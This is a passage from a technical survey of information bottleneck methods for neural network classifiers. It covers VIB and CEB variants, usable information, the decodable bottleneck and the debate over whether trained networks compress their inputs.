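The frozen features cannot explain most of the two-stage method's extra cross-entropy. On MNIST, the frozen classifier had a test cross-entropy of 0.116 nats, which rose to 0.273 after the second stage at λ = 0.005, although accuracy stayed at 96%. High accuracy with poor cross-entropy suggests an overconfident decoder. One likely cause is that the second stage trains on the classifier's outputs for its own training images, which are more confident than its outputs for new images.

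Methods trained with the same λ can also compress by different amounts. When Tavakoli and Bose compare the two-stage method with VIB at the same measured penalty on the separate datasets, their cross-entropies are nearly equal below about 2.5 nats, and VIB does better between about 3 and 6 nats. The two-stage method's advantage on these datasets therefore comes mostly from keeping more information at a given λ rather than from using the same amount better. In the mixed setting, the two-stage method does better below about 4 nats.

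### Serving many values of λ from one training run

Kudo and colleagues' flexible VIB trains one network, with squared error, to map each image to the mean for its class. Without a second stage of training, they can then set any λ by scaling the output by √(1 − λ), adding noise of variance λ and using a decoder given by a formula. On MNIST this took 439 seconds, compared with 528 seconds for a VIB at a single λ. Its curves of relevance against rate were close to VIB's on the training data. Across five datasets, average accuracy was 92.4%, against 92.2% for VIB. It was also 92.4% at λ = 0, so compression made little difference to accuracy. Compression had more effect on calibration, where choosing λ after training cut the average error from 4.4% to 1.0%.

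*Hyper-VIB* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the network's weights depend on λ, using a small added module that rescales the weights in each layer. Training draws a new λ at random for each step. One run replaced a search over separately trained VIBs and took about 80% less time. The separate VIBs lost accuracy quickly at large λ, while the shared network kept more of its accuracy. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sharing weights across all values of λ. That fits the account of early collapse, since features learned under a weak penalty remain available under a strong one.

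Tavakoli and Bose found the same pattern with a network that takes λ as an input and uses it to rescale its layers' activations. At λ = 0.5, the network averaged 45.2% accuracy over the four datasets, compared with 27.7% for separate VIBs and 47.5% for the two-stage method. Averaged over all eight values of λ, its accuracy was 60.9%, below the two-stage method's 65.6%, but its cross-entropy was the lowest of the three. It needed as many training operations as the separate VIBs.

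## Objectives that penalise different information

No training objective can produce a representation above the IB curve, because the curve gives the most information about the target that any encoder can keep at each level of compression.

A new objective can help by moving the optimum to a more useful point or by making the same point easier for a network to reach. The squared and other convex penalties select points that the ordinary Lagrangian skips, and DisenIB also changes which representation is best. Training the features before compressing them only makes a good representation easier to find.

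### Penalising only the surplus

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed penalising the surplus, I(X;T|Y), instead of the rate. With a weight γ on the surplus, the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) maximises

I(T;Y) − γ I(X;T|Y).

(Fischer puts the weight on the relevance instead, so the γ in that paper is 1/γ here.) The surplus equals the rate minus the relevance, so the objective is

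I(T;Y) − γ [I(X;T) − I(T;Y)] = (1 + γ) [I(T;Y) − γ/(1 + γ) × I(X;T)].

The factor 1 + γ is the same for every encoder, so it does not affect which one is best. CEB therefore has the same optima as the IB Lagrangian with λ = γ/(1 + γ). The table shows this in bits for the photographs at γ = 1, or λ = 0.5.

| Representation | Relevance | Surplus | IB Lagrangian | CEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy of X | 0.531 | 1.469 | −0.469 | −0.938 |
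| Species code | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| Blurred code | 0.320 | 0.211 | 0.054 | 0.109 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every CEB score is twice the Lagrangian's, apart from rounding, and the blurred code wins under both.

The Lagrangian both rewards and penalises the information T shares with the label, while CEB only rewards it. Fischer uses this difference to argue for the change, but it doesn't affect the optimum. Under the Lagrangian, a relevant bit adds 1 to the objective and incurs a penalty of λ, for a net gain of 1 − λ, and a surplus bit incurs a penalty of λ. Under CEB, a relevant bit adds 1 and a surplus bit incurs a penalty of γ. The ratio of the surplus-bit penalty to the relevant-bit gain is the same in both cases, because γ = λ/(1 − λ).

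### When zero surplus is possible

Fischer aims for the point where the rate and the relevance both equal I(X;Y), and calls it the Minimum Necessary Information point. A representation there keeps all the information the input has about the label and no other information about the input. When the input determines the label, this is the corner point.

Zero surplus means that once the label is known, T gives no further information about the input. All inputs that can receive a given label must therefore have the same distribution of T. In the photograph example, every photograph can receive the label "cat", so T must have the same distribution for every photograph. The only representations without surplus are then constants and pure noise, which carry no information about the photograph.

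More generally, a representation without surplus can carry only information that is computable from X alone and also from Y alone. Information theorists call this shared part the Gács–Körner common information. As *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) points out, it leaves out any link between X and Y that is merely probable. The target is attainable exactly when the common part accounts for all of I(X;Y), or equivalently, when the label identifies the input's group.

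Fischer states a narrower condition, that relevance can equal the rate only if the input determines the label. The annotators who toss a coin between "cat" and "kitty" are a counterexample, since the species code has a rate and a relevance of 1 bit even though the input doesn't determine the word. Later papers that use the target for data such as paired images and text, including *RePercENT* (2026), state their results only for cases where the target can be reached. *An Information Criterion for Controlled Disentanglement of Multimodal Data* notes that earlier work often ignored cases where it can't be.

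Lossless compression at a positive λ is possible even when the target is unattainable. In the earlier example with unlabelled photographs, the species code carries 0.1 bits more than the target but still maximises the Lagrangian for most values of λ.

Fischer also treats the surplus as a measure of how much further one could compress without predicting worse. This works when labels are certain, because all the surplus is then irrelevant detail. It fails for the noisy photographs, where the species code has a surplus of 0.469 bits but no lossless representation has a lower rate.

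### What the conditional prior changes

CEB differs from VIB only when a network has to approximate the objective. VIB compares the encoder's output with a single prior r(T), while CEB uses a prior r(T|Y) that depends on the label. *DICE* (2021) calls this the only difference between the two trained methods.

Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, describe a simple implementation. The network turns each image into a vector of features and adds Gaussian noise of unit variance. The prior for each class is a Gaussian with the same variance and a learned mean. The penalty, in nats, is half the squared distance between an image's features and the mean for its class. Training therefore pulls the features of images in the same class together but does not pull the classes towards each other.

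CEB removes the largest known distortion in VIB's penalty, which grows as the clusters for different classes separate. In the encoder that Kudo and colleagues derived for the case where the image determines the label, T depends on the image only through the label, so the CEB penalty is zero when the prior for each class matches the encoder's distribution for that class. The clusters can then move further apart without increasing the penalty, and the prediction error can get arbitrarily close to zero.

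One can get the same benefit without leaving VIB. Suppose the decoder applies Bayes' rule to the class priors, an arrangement Fischer calls the consistent classifier:

q(y|t) = p(y) r(t|y) / r(t), where r(t) = Σ p(y) r(t|y).

Substituting this into both losses gives

CEB loss = (1 + γ) × VIB loss − γ H(Y),

provided that VIB uses r(t) as its prior and λ = γ/(1 + γ). Fischer derives the matching prior for γ = 1, and the same algebra works for every weight. In this set-up, CEB is simply VIB with one Gaussian per class in its prior instead of a single Gaussian. That supports a suggestion in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) that CEB's better results may come from a more flexible prior.

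### Accuracy results from 2020

Fischer compared the methods on Fashion MNIST, using four networks for each setting and seven values of λ from about 0.007 to 0.73. CEB was more accurate than VIB at every value, although the two had nearly the same estimated rate. At λ = 0.5 both had a rate of about 2.30 nats, which is the entropy of the label, but VIB was noticeably less accurate. Since the exact objectives are identical, the difference must come from the approximation or the training.

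The same paper reported 97.51% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at λ = 0.5 and 97.06% at λ = 0.007, each from the best of three networks. These networks were larger and also learned to predict in the reverse direction, from label to image. Strong compression pressure did not make them less accurate.

The conditional prior did not prevent early collapse. Fischer and Alemi trained 25 CEB networks on CIFAR-10, and every one with λ above 0.27 ended at chance accuracy, even though training began with almost no penalty and increased it only once accuracy had passed 20%. The other networks scored between 93.9% and 95.1%, compared with 94.4% for an ordinary network. The corner point is the exact optimum for the training data at every λ they tried, so the collapsed networks failed to reach it.

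On ImageNet, CEB raised the accuracy of a standard 50-layer network from 76.0% to 77.2%, and that of networks twice as wide by 1.6 and 1.8 points. Two details weaken this as evidence about compressed representations. Fischer and Alemi trained ten CEB networks per architecture, reported the one with the best test accuracy, and compared it with a single baseline. They also removed the noise at test time, and the noise-free features can carry much more information than the T that the penalty applied to.

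An experiment with random labels shows that training can end far from the optimum of the exact objective. Fischer gave each Fashion MNIST image a fixed random label. Each training image still had only one label, so memorising the labels was optimal at every λ between 0 and 1. Ordinary networks began to memorise them after about 40 epochs (passes through the data). CEB and VIB networks learned nothing in 100 epochs, even at λ = 0.007, which was welcome because the labels held nothing worth learning.

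### Two penalties at once

Zhang and colleagues keep VIB's penalty on the rate and add a conditional penalty. They let C be the group to which a label belongs. C can be the label itself, or a coarser category such as "animal". The rate then has two parts:

I(X;T) = I(T;C) + I(X;T|C).

The first part separates the groups, and the second distinguishes inputs within a group. The identity holds for the same reason that the rate splits into relevance and surplus.

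Their case for two penalties begins with an input of two independent fair bits, C and N. An encoder that outputs C and one that outputs N both have a rate of 1 bit, so a penalty on the rate alone is the same for both. But the output C has no information within groups, while N has 1 bit. A conditional penalty alone doesn't limit the total rate, because a constant and a copy of C both have zero information within groups.

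The argument is correct about penalties but says less about complete objectives, which also reward prediction. If the label is C, the IB Lagrangian gives the first encoder 1 − λ and the second −λ, so it does tell them apart. When C is the label itself, as in all of the paper's classification experiments, the second penalty adds no new optima either. With weights a on the rate and b on the conditional term, the exact objective is

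I(T;Y) − a I(X;T) − b I(X;T|Y) = (1 + b) I(T;Y) − (a + b) I(X;T).

This objective has the same optima as the ordinary Lagrangian with λ = (a + b)/(1 + b). The two weights give independent control only if C differs from the label the network predicts. The conditional penalty then also rewards information about C, because I(X;T|C) = I(X;T) − I(T;C).

For training, Zhang and colleagues replace the conditional term with a divergence from a prior for each group:

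average KL[p(T|X) ‖ r(T|C)] = I(X;T|C) + average KL[p(T|C) ‖ r(T|C)].

This follows from splitting the log-ratio of p(t|x) to r(t|c) into the log-ratio of p(t|x) to p(t|c) plus that of p(t|c) to r(t|c), and averaging each part. The first average is the information within groups, and the second is the prior mismatch. The paper uses Gaussian priors with equal variance and centres that are all the same distance from each other.

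The two trained penalties can still have different effects where the exact penalties have the same effect. The conditional penalty tightens each class but does not constrain the distance between classes. The rate penalty uses a single prior, which pulls all classes towards one centre and stops that distance from growing without limit.

### What the second penalty added in experiments

The largest gain was on BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images in eight classes, with 20 training images per class. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, rose from 63.49% with neither penalty to 72.22% with both. It rose from 92.90% to 94.52% with the full training set of 11,959 images, and from 45.31% to 48.72% with four images per class.

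With 20 images per class, the conditional penalty alone achieved most of the gain, reaching 71.84%. Adding the rate penalty raised this by 0.38 points, much less than the standard deviation of about 1.8 points between runs. The weights also correspond to nearly the same λ: about 0.0030 for the rate penalty alone, 0.0027 for the conditional penalty alone and 0.0030 for both. Any real differences between the three therefore come mostly from the priors and the training.

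Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with center loss, an older technique that pulls each image's features towards the average for its class. In separate runs with 20 images per class, center loss reached 68.85% and the two-penalty method 71.29%. Center loss resembles the conditional penalty without the added noise, which may explain why it was the strongest of the outside methods.

The other experiments cover CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. The segmentation datasets DRIVE, STARE and CHASEDB1 contain images of retinal blood vessels, and GLAS contains images of glands in colon tissue. Segmentation scores are the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area that either covers.

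| Dataset | No penalty | Rate only | Conditional only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 images per class (balanced accuracy) | 56.0% | 58.0% | 57.8% | 58.0% |
| DRIVE (overlap) | 55.6% | 58.2% | 58.2% | 58.3% |
| STARE (overlap) | 50.5% | 53.0% | 53.1% | 53.2% |
| CHASEDB1 (overlap) | 55.3% | 57.2% | 57.2% | 57.4% |
| GLAS, 120 training images (overlap) | 81.3% | 81.5% | 81.2% | 81.6% |
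| GLAS, 8 training images (overlap) | 60.1% | 60.4% | 54.4% | 61.1% |

Using both penalties gave the best average in every row, but it usually beat the better single penalty by 0.2 points or less. The exception is GLAS with eight training images, where the conditional penalty alone did worse than no penalty, while using both did better.

In the segmentation experiments, C was the number of foreground pixels in the 3 × 3 square around each pixel, so the two weights were not equivalent to a single λ. The choice of C made little difference. In a separate test averaged over the four datasets, overlap was 62.40% when C was the pixel's own label, 62.66% when it was the count and 62.75% when it was the exact pattern of the square.

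### Charging for the entropy of the representation

Strouse and Schwab's deterministic information bottleneck (2017) maximises I(T;Y) − λ H(T). Since H(T) = I(X;T) + H(T|X), this equals the IB Lagrangian minus λ H(T|X), which penalises randomness in the encoder.

An optimal encoder then needs no randomness. For a fixed joint distribution of X and Y, I(T;Y) is a convex function of the encoder's probabilities, and H(T) is concave. The objective is therefore convex, and a convex function on a set of probabilities reaches its maximum at an extreme point, where the encoder assigns each input a single output.

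This changes the result for noisy labels. At λ = 0.5, the blurred code scores better than the species code under the Lagrangian. Both codes have an entropy of 1 bit, so under the new objective the species code scores 0.031 and the blurred code −0.180. Under this objective, the species code is the best of all encoders at every λ between 0 and 0.531, and a constant is best above that. In this example, the deterministic bottleneck therefore reaches the lossless floor at a positive λ, which the Lagrangian never does.

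The same holds for any problem with finitely many inputs. The inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so every grouping that loses relevance loses at least some fixed amount. If λ is small enough, no reduction in entropy can make up for that loss. Z, which groups inputs together exactly when their label probabilities match, has the lowest entropy of the groupings that lose no relevance.

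The floor stays the same, and the threshold for λ can be tiny. If outdoor cats are labelled "cat" 89% of the time and other cats 90%, keeping them separate adds 0.5 bits of entropy but only about 0.0001 bits of relevance. The lossless grouping scores better only when λ is below about 0.0002. At any ordinary λ, optimising the objective merges the two kinds of cat, which is probably what a user would want.

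The method also lacks fine control, since for the photographs it can produce only the species code or nothing. When labels are certain, its objective still does not favour groupings that make sense to a person. It is also hard to use with neural networks, because the entropy of a continuous T is infinite and a deterministic grouping changes in jumps that gradient descent cannot follow.

### Reversing the divergence

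The IB Lagrangian measures lost relevance by KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)], averaged over inputs and their representations. Piran, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2020), in *The Dual Information Bottleneck*, swap the two distributions and minimise

I(X;T) + (1/λ) × average KL[p(y|t) ‖ p(y|x)].

Here p(y|t) is the decoder's forecast, which may differ from the true label probabilities given T. The best forecast for a merged group is now a normalised geometric mean of its members' label probabilities instead of their ordinary average. Suppose a code merges two equally common kinds of cat that receive the label "cat" 90% and 60% of the time. The true probability of that label for the group is 75%, but the dual method forecasts 78.6%.

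Piran and colleagues give two reasons for accepting this. If the label probabilities have an exponential form in a few features of the input, the dual solutions keep that form and can be computed from those features alone. The dual objective also bounds the rate, averaged over the representations, at which the error probability falls as observations increase.

It cannot raise the IB curve, and its solutions retain no more relevant information than ordinary IB solutions at the same λ. In a small example with five inputs and two labels, the two curves were almost indistinguishable, and they converge as λ approaches zero.

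The reversed divergence is infinite if the forecast gives any probability to a label that the input cannot have. If every label is certain, merging a cat input with a dog input therefore makes the divergence infinite, and only lossless representations remain. To recover a trade-off, Piran and colleagues replace these labels with a noise model, such as a table of how often a classifier confuses each pair of classes. The result then depends on the noise they choose.

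On Fashion MNIST, the networks that Piran and colleagues trained reached a given relevance at a lower rate than VIB, except at high rates. On CIFAR-10, the version that used a confusion table performed much like VIB, while a version that added Gaussian noise to the labels retained far less label information at the same rate. All of them had roughly the same accuracy. They report that their CIFAR-100 results did not fully agree with those on the other two datasets.

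## Why mutual information is not accuracy

On CIFAR-10, some of Piran and colleagues' networks retained far less label information than others at the same rate, yet all had roughly the same accuracy. This is possible because mutual information depends on all the label probabilities, while accuracy depends only on which label is most likely.

### One bit for the best guess, two for the probabilities

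Suppose an input takes four equally likely values, A, B, C and D, which have label 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Both labels are equally common, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Given the input, 0.720 bits of uncertainty about the label remain on average, so I(X;Y) is 0.280 bits. The best guess is label 1 for A and B and label 0 for C and D, and it is right 75% of the time.

The *best-guess code* records only which label is more likely. It has a rate of 1 bit and is still 75% accurate, but it retains only 0.189 of the 0.280 bits of relevance. Retaining all 0.280 bits requires a rate of at least 2 bits, the lossless floor, because all four inputs have different label probabilities.

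A representation with a rate below 1 bit cannot reach 75% accuracy, because it would have to mix inputs with different best guesses. More generally, if each input has a unique best guess, the lowest rate that preserves the best possible accuracy is the entropy of that guess. With K classes, this entropy is at most log₂ K bits, however noisy the labels are. Ten classes therefore need at most 3.32 bits, even when keeping all the information about the label would take infinitely many.

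The best-guess code discards the difference between a confident guess and a doubtful one. Its forecast of 75% is correct on average, but too low for A and too high for B. This difference matters if a system can refer doubtful cases to a person. With the full input, the system could answer only A and D, half of all cases, and be right 90% of the time. With the best-guess code, it would be right 75% of the time on whichever half it answered.

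### More information, lower accuracy

A *three-value code* keeps A and D separate but merges B with C. It retains 0.266 bits of relevance, more than the best-guess code, but its accuracy is only 70% because the merged group has a 50:50 chance of either label. *A Semidefinite Programming Based Search Strategy for Feature Selection with Mutual Information Measure* (2014) warns of the same reversal when choosing input features by their mutual information with the label.

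The IB Lagrangian can be higher for the less accurate code. At λ = 0.1, it is 0.116 bits for the three-value code and 0.089 bits for the best-guess code. The optimum over all encoders is a slightly blurred three-value code, with a rate of 1.24 bits, a relevance of 0.245 bits and an accuracy of 69%. The best-guess code has a lower rate and a higher accuracy, so the Lagrangian is the wrong objective for someone who cares only about those two quantities.

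Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2009), in *On surrogate loss functions and f-divergences*, proved a general result for problems with two labels. They asked when a training loss ranks representations in the same order as the error rate, if each representation gets its best possible classifier. That lowest error is

error = ½(1 − V), where V = Σ |P(Y=1, T=t) − P(Y=0, T=t)|.

V is 0.5 for the best-guess code and 0.4 for the three-value code. The lowest hinge loss (the loss used in support vector machines) is 1 − V, so it always ranks representations in the same order as the error. The lowest logistic loss is H(Y|T), which ranks these two codes in the opposite order. Nguyen and colleagues show that only losses whose lowest value is related to V in this way agree with the error for every distribution. *Multiclass Classification, Information, Divergence, and Surrogate Risk* (Duchi, Khosravi and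 Ruan, 2016) extends the analysis to any number of classes.

These theorems do not make logarithmic loss a bad way to train a classifier. If the representation is fixed, or can keep the whole input, minimising the loss gives both the right probabilities and the best guesses. The conflict arises when a limit on the representation forces a choice about what to discard.

The extra information can also become useful if the label frequencies change. Nguyen and colleagues discuss a result of Blackwell which implies that if one representation separates the labels better than another by any of a broad family of measures, it must allow a lower error at some label frequencies. Suppose label 1 becomes four times as common as label 0, while the mix of inputs within each label stays the same. The three-value code and the full input then both allow 85% accuracy, while the best-guess code allows 80%, the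 same as always guessing label 1.

### What Fano's inequality guarantees

Fano's inequality is H(Y|T) ≤ h(e) + e log(K − 1), where K is the number of classes and e is the probability of guessing Y incorrectly from T. A representation with too little relevance must therefore cause errors, but the inequality does not imply that a representation with more relevance will cause fewer.

Hellman and Raviv's upper bound on the error of the best possible classifier is half of H(Y|T) in bits, as stated in *Dimension Reduction by Mutual Information Discriminant Analysis* (2012). The two bounds leave a wide range of possible errors for the codes above.

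| Representation | Relevance (bits) | Fano's lower bound on error | Lowest actual error | Hellman–Raviv upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 0.280 | 19.9% | 25% | 36.0% |
| Three-value code | 0.266 | 20.6% | 30% | 36.7% |
| Best-guess code | 0.189 | 25.0% | 25% | 40.6% |

The best-guess code meets Fano's bound exactly, because the chance of error is the same for both of its values.

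With more classes, the same mutual information can allow a wider range of accuracies. Merging ten equally common digits into five pairs retains 2.32 of the label's 3.32 bits and allows at most 50% accuracy. A noisy copy of the label, with errors spread evenly over the other nine digits, retains the same 2.32 bits but is right 86.5% of the time.

With two equally common labels, the bounds meet at an error of 50% when T carries no information about the label. For any number of classes, they also meet at an error of zero when H(Y|T) reaches zero, so relevance high enough to bring H(Y|T) near zero does guarantee high accuracy. Fano's inequality also gives a lower bound on information from a measured error rate, but *Estimating mutual information in high dimensions via classification error* (2016) notes that this bound can be "a vast underestimate". In the four-input example, an error of 25% guarantees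 only 0.189 bits, although the full input carries 0.280.

### Information that a simple classifier cannot use

So far, we have assumed the best possible classifier for each representation, but a real classifier may be unable to use any of the information. One-to-one relabelling doesn't change mutual information, so scrambling a representation reversibly can make it harder to read without changing its rate or relevance. *Aggregated Learning* (2020) makes the related point that one still has to build a classifier after solving the bottleneck problem.

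Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, made this the centre of their critique. They ask for four properties in a representation:

- It should keep all the information about the label.
- It should discard whatever is unnecessary for estimating the label.
- A simple decision rule should be enough to read the label from it.
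- Small amounts of noise or distortion in the input should not change it much.

The IB Lagrangian expresses only the first two. Amjad and Geiger leave out disentanglement, the separation of features into independent parts, because they doubt that it reliably helps classification. Features that people understand, such as an object's size and weight, need not be independent.

To show that the third property is missing, they take inputs from four separate regions of equal probability, with labels 0, 1, 0 and 1. One network puts its outputs for label 0 below 1/2 and those for label 1 above it. Another puts outputs for both labels on each side of 1/2. The two networks have the same value under the bottleneck objective before their outputs are turned into decisions. When only whether the output exceeds 1/2 is recorded, both results have a rate of 1 bit, but the first retains the full 1 bit about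 the label and the second retains none.

Another pair of networks illustrates the fourth property. Both give the same output for every input that can occur, but one network's output changes abruptly just outside the regions where those inputs lie, so a little noise can change its answer. No objective based only on the joint distribution of X, Y and T can distinguish the two networks. Detecting the difference requires noisy or altered inputs.

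Amjad and Geiger assume that the joint distribution of X and Y is known, so better estimates or more data would not remove the problem. They suggest several changes to the objective:

- Including the final decision rule makes the objective favour outputs that the rule can read, though it does not make the network robust.
- Adding noise to T inside the network favours well-separated clusters, because the noise would otherwise confuse nearby values that stand for different labels.
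- Replacing the mutual informations with other quantities can reward simplicity or robustness directly.

VIB uses the last two. Its noise, Gaussian prior and cross-entropy are sensitive to how T is arranged, so the prior mismatch that distorts VIB's rate penalty may also encourage compact clusters. Amjad and Geiger conclude that bottleneck training succeeds because of such changes rather than the original objective. Their examples prove that the objective does not guarantee simplicity or robustness. Their claim about why the training succeeds is weaker, because they infer it from the design of other people's methods instead of removing each change and measuring the effect.

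### Counting only usable information

Whether scrambling matters depends on the classifier. A powerful decoder might undo it, while a linear one could not. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a set V of allowed predictors. The lowest average logarithmic loss that any predictor in V can achieve from T is

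H_V(Y|T) = min over f in V of the average of −log f(Y|T).

H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without T. The *usable information* is the difference,

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T).

The definition requires that predictors be allowed to ignore T, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

In the earlier noisy exclusive-or example, the input is two random signs and the label is their product, flipped 10% of the time. The signs carry 0.531 bits about the label, but a linear classifier can use none of them because neither sign alone is correlated with the label. Computing the product raises the usable information from zero to 0.531 bits. Processing can therefore increase usable information, although by the data processing inequality it can never increase mutual information with the label. Xu and colleagues give the example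 of encrypted messages, where the ciphertext and the plain text can carry the same mutual information about a target, but a language model can use only the plain text.

Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues bound the estimation error by the sum of two terms, one that grows with the richness of V and one that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. This bound can still be loose. If every log-probability is within 5 nats of zero, the second term alone is 0.24 nats for 10,000 examples at 90% confidence.

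One experiment aimed to recover the order of frames in videos of moving digits. When the digits moved deterministically, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so it could not reveal the order. Usable information, measured with a neural network as the predictor, recovered the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart. When the motion was partly random, usable information recovered the whole order.

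Usable information can still differ from accuracy because it is also based on logarithmic loss. Any classifier that can set a separate probability for each code value can use all the information in both the best-guess code and the three-value code. The three-value code therefore still has more usable information than the best-guess code, despite its lower accuracy.

### The decodable bottleneck

Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, build a training objective from this idea. They call a representation *V-sufficient* if it has the highest possible usable information about the label. To measure what is left over, they take the inputs of one class, give them arbitrary new labels, and ask how well a predictor in V can learn those labels from T. A *V-minimal* representation has the least usable information about such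 arbitrary labels, averaged over classes and labellings, among all V-sufficient ones. The objective to maximise is

I_V(T→Y) − κ × (average usable information about arbitrary labels),

where κ is a weight.

Their main theorem assumes that the input determines the label and that the training set contains every class. Under these assumptions, if T is V-sufficient and V-minimal, every predictor in V that minimises the training loss also has the lowest possible test loss. This is because no predictor in V can treat two inputs from the same class differently, so one that does well on the training examples of a class must do equally well on new ones.

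When V contains every predictor, these representations are the ordinary minimal sufficient ones. A plain copy of the label satisfies the new definition whenever V contains a predictor that can read it, so the corner point remains a solution. The new objective also allows representations with a higher rate, as long as predictors in V cannot use the extra information.

The assumption that the labels are certain matters. If V contains every predictor, removing all the usable surplus removes the whole surplus, I(X;T|Y). For the photographs with noisy labels, T then contains no information about the species.

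In practice, Dubois and colleagues attach three or four extra classifiers to the encoder. These learn to predict the arbitrary labels, while the encoder learns to make that task harder. On CIFAR-10, the team then trained new classifiers on the finished representations and measured the average test loss, as well as the loss of a "worst" classifier chosen to fit the training data but do badly on the test data.

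| How the encoder was trained | Worst test loss | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 10.23 | 4.62 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units) | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| VIB | 1.82 | 1.76 |
| Decodable bottleneck, V too small | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| Decodable bottleneck, V too large | 1.94 | 1.74 |
| Decodable bottleneck, V matched to the classifier | 1.41 | 1.38 |

Matching V to the later classifier worked best, which supports the theory. But the set-up favoured the method. The team trained the encoder and classifier separately and used no other regularisation, and without any regularisation the average loss was worse than if all ten classes had been given equal probability. In ordinary classifier training, the decodable bottleneck did slightly worse than dropout. Past a κ of about 10, narrowing the gap between training and test performance further meant losing a lot of usable label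 information, so there was again a trade-off when training data was limited.

Dubois and colleagues also measured the usable surplus in 562 convolutional networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly. The surplus had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the gap between training and test accuracy, compared with 0.39 for the best of four older measures. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical orderings. A V larger than the network's own classifier gave a slightly higher correlation, 0.48, which they had not expected.

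### Later uses and a remaining limit

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) defines V as the set of functions that a component of the model under study can compute. It reports usable information as a share of mutual information. That share cannot exceed 100% if V includes a predictor that always outputs the overall label frequencies.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version of mutual information for single examples, which can be negative when the input misleads the predictor. With the best-guess code, a correct guess raises the probability of the true label from 50% to 75%, giving 0.585 bits, and a wrong guess lowers it to 25%, giving −1 bit. There are three correct guesses for every wrong one, so the average is the code's 0.189 bits.

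A different predictor may find information that the chosen one cannot. Xu and colleagues tested features trained to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one family of neural networks. On three datasets, other families could still extract the attribute. Whether a representation counts as minimal can also depend on the predictor. A representation that includes an encrypted copy of the whole input could count as minimal for every predictor unable to decrypt it, even though its rate, I(X;T), would be as high as the input's.

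## Whether accurate networks compress their inputs

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that ordinary classifier training compresses the input even though it does not penalize the rate. They also thought this compression largely explained why deep networks predict well on new data. If they were right, successful networks would combine strong compression with high accuracy without needing a special objective.

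### Fitting, then compression

Their main experiment used an artificial task whose input was 12 binary digits, giving 4,096 equally likely inputs and an entropy of 12 bits. The label was a slightly noisy yes-or-no function of the input, with I(X;Y) of about 0.99 bits. The probability of each label depended only on which of 64 groups the input belonged to. A representation therefore needed at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits about the input to keep all the information about the label, and at least 6 of the 12 bits were irrelevant.

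The network had seven layers, with 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Its hidden units used tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained it by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. They repeated the training from 50 random starting points and plotted each layer's estimated rate and retained relevance during training.

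The plots showed two phases. The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred epochs, then lost information about the input over the thousands of epochs that followed. When the training set contained 85% of the inputs, the layers' information about the label mostly kept rising during this compression phase.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to randomness in training. After about 350 epochs, the average gradient became small compared with its variation between batches, so the weights moved almost at random. They argued that this diffusion maximizes uncertainty about the input while keeping training error low, which minimizes the rate.

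Even in this experiment, layers trained on only 5% of the inputs lost label information during the compression phase, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby blamed the overfitting largely on compression. They also listed larger networks and real-world problems as open questions. Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), kept the two-phase account.

### The rate of a network without noise

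An ordinary trained network adds no noise, so the input determines T exactly and H(T|X) is zero. For a finite set of inputs, the rate is then the entropy of T. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain why this makes the rate useless for following training. The tanh function is strictly increasing, so for almost any choice of weights, different inputs give different outputs. With n equally likely inputs, the rate is therefore log n at every layer and every epoch, which is 12 bits in the experiment above. The retained relevance stays at I(X;Y) for the same reason. Even the layer with two units can keep all 12 bits, because a pair of real numbers can take 4,096 different values.

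If the inputs vary continuously, the rate of such a network is infinite for almost all weights. But a rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and outputs zero for any negative number, so a network with ReLUs can merge inputs, which lowers the true rate.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby obtained a changing rate by *binning*. They divided each unit's output range into 30 equal intervals and recorded only which interval each output fell into. Because the input determines the recorded intervals, the information they carry about the input equals their entropy.

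A single tanh unit is enough to show the effect. The unit computes tanh(wx) for four equally likely inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2, so its true rate is 2 bits for any nonzero weight w. The last three columns give the rate estimated by binning, in bits.

| Weight w | Outputs for inputs 1 and 2 | 2 bins | 30 bins | 2,000 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 and 0.020 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.462 and 0.762 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
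| 3 | 0.9951 and 0.99999 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Weights tend to grow during training. With 30 bins, a growing weight produces an apparent fitting phase followed by an apparent compression phase, although the unit never loses any information about its input. With 2 or 2,000 bins, neither phase appears. The network itself does no binning, so it gives no basis for deciding which number of bins is right.

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) varied the bin size for the network from the 2017 experiment. As the bins shrank, the curves approached a constant 8.3 nats, or the full 12 bits.

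### Changing the activation function

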